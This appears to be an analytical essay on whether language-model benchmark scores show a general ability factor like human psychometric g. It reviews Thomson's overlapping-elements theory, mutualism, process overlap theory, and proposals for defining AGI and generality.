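Psychologists infer *g* from differences between people. Someone with a larger vocabulary than most also tends to have a better memory and do better at spatial puzzles. The average correlation between diverse mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, add that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

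The letter *g* has two meanings. Psychometric *g* is the factor that an analyst calculates from test scores, and its existence is well established. Psychological *g* is a supposed cause of the correlations among those scores, such as mental speed, and is much more controversial. The factor in benchmark scores corresponds to psychometric *g*.

Some of the best evidence for human *g* has no counterpart yet for language models. For example, Krakauer cites a study in which the *g* factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

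### Is the factor stronger in language models?

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between their 12 tests, and their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They suggest that the tests partly explain why these figures are higher than in humans. A language model doesn't get tired or vary from day to day, so it can answer thousands of questions with little noise in its scores. The tests had a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. The subtests of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults, have an average reliability of 0.88 according to its manual, and probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The 12 tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with no spatial tests, for example, and similar tests tend to correlate more strongly.

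Ilić and Gignac doubt that either reason is enough. Their six shortest tests, with 29 to 53 questions each, still correlated at 0.63 on average. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales (the family that includes the WAIS-IV) are also narrow, but they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

But these checks take the reasons one at a time. To combine them, we can compare the language models with the verbal subtests and also correct for noise, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities:

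| Tests | Observed average correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| People, diverse tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.57 (reliability 0.88) or 0.58 to 0.64 (reliability 0.78) |
| People, Wechsler verbal subtests | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.63 to 0.68 (reliability 0.88) or 0.71 to 0.77 (reliability 0.78) |
| Language models, 12 tests | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The two reasons together explain most of the difference if the lower reliability is right, but a clear gap remains if the manual's figure is right. The six short tests also suggest a small gap, since their average reliability of 0.87 is close to the manual's figure for people and their correlation of 0.63 is only slightly higher than that of the verbal subtests.

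A third reason, which Ilić and Gignac don't discuss, is that ability varies widely in their sample, which strengthens the correlations. If all 12 tests had equal loadings, ability would account for 73% of the variance in each. Reducing the standard deviation of ability to 58% of its value, with nothing else changed, would then lower the average correlation to 0.475, the human figure. The wide range also helps explain the high reliabilities. The US history test has only 48 questions, so luck with the questions adds about 7 points of noise, but the scores have a standard deviation of 31 points.

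Researchers can at least try to draw a representative sample of a country's adults. Language models have no comparable population, so no particular range of ability is the right one to sample, and average correlations have varied as a result. Gignac and Szodorai report 0.56 for the 29 language models that Burnell and colleagues studied, while Krakauer found 0.82 across eight benchmarks. That gap is as large as the one between Ilić and Gignac's result and the human average, so we can't conclude that the general-ability factor is stronger in language models than in people.

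### A common cause or overlapping elements

Charles Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every test requires. Later researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons as the common cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that there is ample evidence that such factors matter for intelligence, but that none is generally accepted as its single cause.

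Godfrey Thomson's alternative, introduced earlier with 100 small skills, also works with very few skills. Suppose language models differ in four independent elements, a, b, c and d, with equal variance. The score on each of four tests is the sum of three of these elements. The last column gives the scores of a language model with a = 2, b = −1, c = 0 and d = 1.

| Test | Elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
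| 1 | b + c + d | 0 |
| 2 | a + c + d | 3 |
| 3 | a + b + d | 2 |
| 4 | a + b + c | 1 |

If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 3. Any two tests share two elements, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3. A single factor with loadings of 0.82 reproduces all six correlations perfectly and accounts for 67% of the variance, almost the same as in Ilić and Gignac's data. Yet no element affects all four tests. The factor score ranks the language models by a + b + c + d, so it summarizes their total well, but this total is not a fifth element that causes the scores.

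Tests can also have unequal loadings. If a test uses a random share p of a large pool of elements, its expected loading is √p. A test that uses 80% of the pool and one that uses 50% will share about 40% of it, and their correlation will be 0.4/√(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, which is the product of √0.8 and √0.5. On this account, the loading of 0.97 that Federiakin found for BBH would mean BBH uses about 94% of the elements, which isn't absurd for a benchmark with 23 different tasks.

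Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that psychologists have raised to Thomson's theory:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should use few elements.
- Some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas the loss of widely shared elements should affect many abilities.

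### Mutual reinforcement

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and then help each other grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

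Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities were independent of each other, so the correlations between abilities were close to zero when no ability helped another. When every M, the strength of that help, was 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted well.

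We can get the same result by hand. With 16 abilities and every M at 0.05, the solution is

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05.

If each limit has a variance of 1, the expression in brackets has a variance of 1 + 0.4 + 0.64 = 2.04. Two such expressions have a covariance of 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04, so their correlation is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. As in Thomson's account, the factor reflects a total, which may be high in one person because of an excellent memory and in another because of a gift for languages.

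Van der Maas and colleagues also divided the abilities into four groups and made them help each other more within groups (0.08) than between groups (0.02). This produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like the structure of real intelligence tests. Some versions of mutualism imply the same covariances as a factor model. Others, such as one in which the abilities help each other around a circle, do not match any factor model. Test scores could therefore, in principle, be evidence against some versions.

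### Overlapping executive processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but its elements differ in kind. Some are executive processes, such as controlling attention, which many kinds of test require. Others are specific to verbal, spatial or other material. The tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of executive processes, and tests with similar material correlate more because they also share specific processes. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues conclude that *g* does not reflect a general cognitive ability.

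Kovacs and Conway used this theory to simulate test scores that didn't depend on any single ability, and a factor model with a general factor at the top still fitted the data. In *What Is IQ?*, they therefore treat IQ as emerging from the separate processes. On this view, a high IQ results from doing well on the tests, so it can't explain why someone does well on them.

### Which explanations could apply to trained networks

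A common cause of the correlations between benchmark scores is plausible for language models, because developers vary size, training data and other things that affect nearly every skill. Such causes may produce many separate skills in a model, so they are compatible with Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping elements.

Thomson's theory seems to transfer easily to language models in one respect, because training text contains an enormous number of separate facts and methods, and each model plausibly learns some share of them. But the second objection to his theory has a close parallel in Ilić and Gignac's data. Two of their tests consist of different questions from the same MMLU subject, elementary mathematics, yet correlate at only 0.35, while European history and health science correlate at 0.94. Noise isn't the main reason for the low correlation, since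 correcting for it raises the 0.35 only to 0.44. These results are puzzling for Thomson's theory but don't refute it, because scores near the guessing level may have weakened the relation between the mathematics tests.

The objection about brain damage is easier to investigate in a language model than in a person, because researchers can switch off chosen parts of the model and rerun all the benchmarks. Widely shared elements become more likely if the damage usually lowers many scores together, and less likely if it usually lowers only one.

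Mutualism requires skills to help each other during training. Better reading probably helps a language model learn from mathematical text, but skills may also compete for a limited number of parameters, which would make some values of M negative. If the theory is right, the correlations should be weak at first and grow as the abilities develop. Developers often save copies of a language model during training, so a researcher with many training runs could compare the correlations at early and late stages. Scores near chance would also correlate weakly, so the benchmarks would have to be easy enough for the early copies to score above chance.

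Process overlap would require something in language models that functions like executive processes. Keeping track of a long prompt is a candidate, since failing at it could lower scores in any subject. Gignac and Szodorai compare the context window, the amount of text a language model can process at once, with human memory span. They also suggest varying the speed and efficiency of AI systems experimentally to see how the correlations change. Such experiments, which psychologists can't do with people, would be better evidence about causes than another factor analysis.

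### Differences between systems and mechanisms inside them

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, thought it was a mistake to call *g* a psychological process. A researcher can study a process in one person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did when he discovered basic facts about memory by testing only himself. But nobody can find *g* in one person's scores, because it describes how differences between people on one test correlate with their differences on other tests.

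The same applies to language models. Krakauer suggests that the general factor is closer to a real mechanism if the correlations come from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use, than if they come from shared training text. But a mechanism that works identically in every language model can't produce correlations between scores, because it doesn't vary. All language models could have an excellent general reasoning mechanism without a general factor appearing in their scores. Conversely, the four-element example produces a strong factor without any general mechanism.

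Evidence about one system requires repeated measurements of it. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study by Florian Schmiedek and colleagues in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months, to see whether a person who did unusually well on one test on a given day also did well on the others. The abilities rose and fell together, especially working memory and memory for events, but less strongly than they correlate across people. A finished language model doesn't vary from day to day in this way, since its parameters stay the same. The nearest equivalent would be to follow one language model through training and check whether its skills improve at the same points, after removing the overall upward trend.

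Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that psychology still studies general mechanisms and individual differences in separate fields. They argue that joining the two requires models of the mechanisms that also explain the correlations between test scores. For language models, this would mean connecting factor analysis to research on what happens inside the models.

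### Level of ability and real-world results

A strong general factor doesn't mean the systems are highly able. Adding 30 points to every language model's score on every benchmark would leave all the correlations, and so the general factor, unchanged. The language models Ilić and Gignac tested answered 49% of questions correctly on average and only 18% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, yet their general factor was stronger than the human one. Similarly, the general factors found in dogs and deer don't imply high ability.

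Human *g* matters to psychologists mainly because it predicts outcomes outside testing. Gignac and Szodorai list success at school, occupation, income, avoidance of fatal accidents and length of life. None of this evidence transfers to language models. A vocabulary test can predict how well people do in a job that never requires them to define words, because vocabulary correlates with many other abilities in people. Whether it correlates with the same abilities in language models has to be tested separately. Gignac and Szodorai therefore want AI researchers to develop their own outcome measures, such as contributions to science and effects on human productivity.

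Developers also optimize language models against known benchmarks, and benchmark designers know what current models can do, as Krakauer notes. Some people practise for tests, but human testing has no similar feedback loop in which results shape the design of later test-takers.

### The same answer from different processes

A test may also measure different things in people and language models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, warn that language models sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning, which a benchmark that checks only final answers can't detect. Stored knowledge can also replace reasoning. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that connected points always differ. A language model that knows the relevant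 theorem only has to look for a loop with an odd number of points.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, requires proofs in an abstract notation that a program can check. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition but was consistently in the bottom half of 24 language models on ProofGrid. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, while the related model o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that language models often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. This instability would be hard to see in a factor score, because most benchmarks present each question in only one way.

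These results show that a high score can have several sources, but people also use stored knowledge and shortcuts. To decide whether a benchmark measures the same ability in people and language models, researchers would need to compare the errors both make on the same questions and test whether the questions have the same relative difficulty for both.

### Intelligence or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perception and thought. Their definition of artificial intelligence replaces perception and thought with computational algorithms. Because both definitions require the goal to be new, a test of things someone has studied measures achievement rather than intelligence, even if the questions are hard.

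They support the distinction with studies of practice. Two students, who presumably started out remembering about seven digits like most adults, could remember 68 and 82 after some 250 hours of training. Other research found that training people to remember digits did not improve their memory for letters. People who repeatedly take a test of visual patterns also score higher, mostly because they learn the format and improve their test-taking strategy. If an AI system has trained on similar questions, or the test itself has leaked into its training data, a high score may likewise reflect that training rather than general ability.

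In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai judged that the evidence supported "artificial achievement" better than artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, partly because they had no spatial tests and no good tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material.

A factor analysis can't settle whether a general factor reflects an ability to solve new problems or learned knowledge, because scores on achievement tests correlate positively too. Scores on new problems are better evidence, especially if the solutions didn't exist when developers trained the language model. But it isn't obvious how new a problem has to be. An algebra question with new numbers can still be solved by a familiar method, and most human intelligence tests also allow people to use methods they have learned. I would treat novelty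 as a matter of degree and report how scores change as questions become less like the training data.

### What to call the factor

AI researchers commonly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a level of ability, usually human level. Gignac and Szodorai want to define it instead as the shared variance in the performance of AI systems across diverse tasks, including verbal and spatial ones. Their main argument is that this definition is consistent with psychology, where general intelligence appears at every level of ability. The definition also allows researchers to test for AGI with ordinary statistics.

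Defining AGI as shared variance has awkward consequences, though. Shared variance exists only in a group, so a single system could never have AGI, however much it could do, while a group of very weak systems could. If every system answered every question correctly, there would be no variance and therefore no AGI. People who ask whether AGI has arrived usually want to know what a system can do, which shared variance doesn't measure.

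Krakauer starts from the same psychological meaning and argues that claims about AGI should concern the correlations between benchmarks over time. He concludes that the general factor weakened as developers specialized, so he recommends putting less emphasis on AGI and speaking of the "Dimension of Intelligence", which lets people, animals and machines have different combinations of abilities. He also objects to testing language models without tools, which he compares to testing literate people without letting them write. His proposal allows for differences that a single number hides. But the number of dimensions depends heavily on which tasks and systems a researcher includes, so, like the strength of the general factor, it is not a fixed property of AI.

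Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains performance. They keep only the first. They answer the objection that intelligence is real by arguing that overlapping demands and shared features of learning problems can explain why performance on different tasks correlates, so evaluators don't need to assume a further property. Thomson's example supports this reply, but it shows only that a common ability is unnecessary to explain the correlations, not that it doesn't exist.

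One definition of generality is a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. A single language model can have this property, whereas shared variance is defined only across a group of models. Expected performance is also close to what users want to know. However, someone has to choose the distribution, and a hospital and a software company would choose different tasks and could rank the same language models differently.

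Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because one system may fail on easy tasks and another on hard ones. They add a measure that is higher when a system's successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. As written, this measure can give a more able system a lower score. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another every task up to difficulty 2, the formula gives the first a generality of 3.5 and the second only 1.2. The measure would need to be adjusted for ability, or at least reported alongside it.
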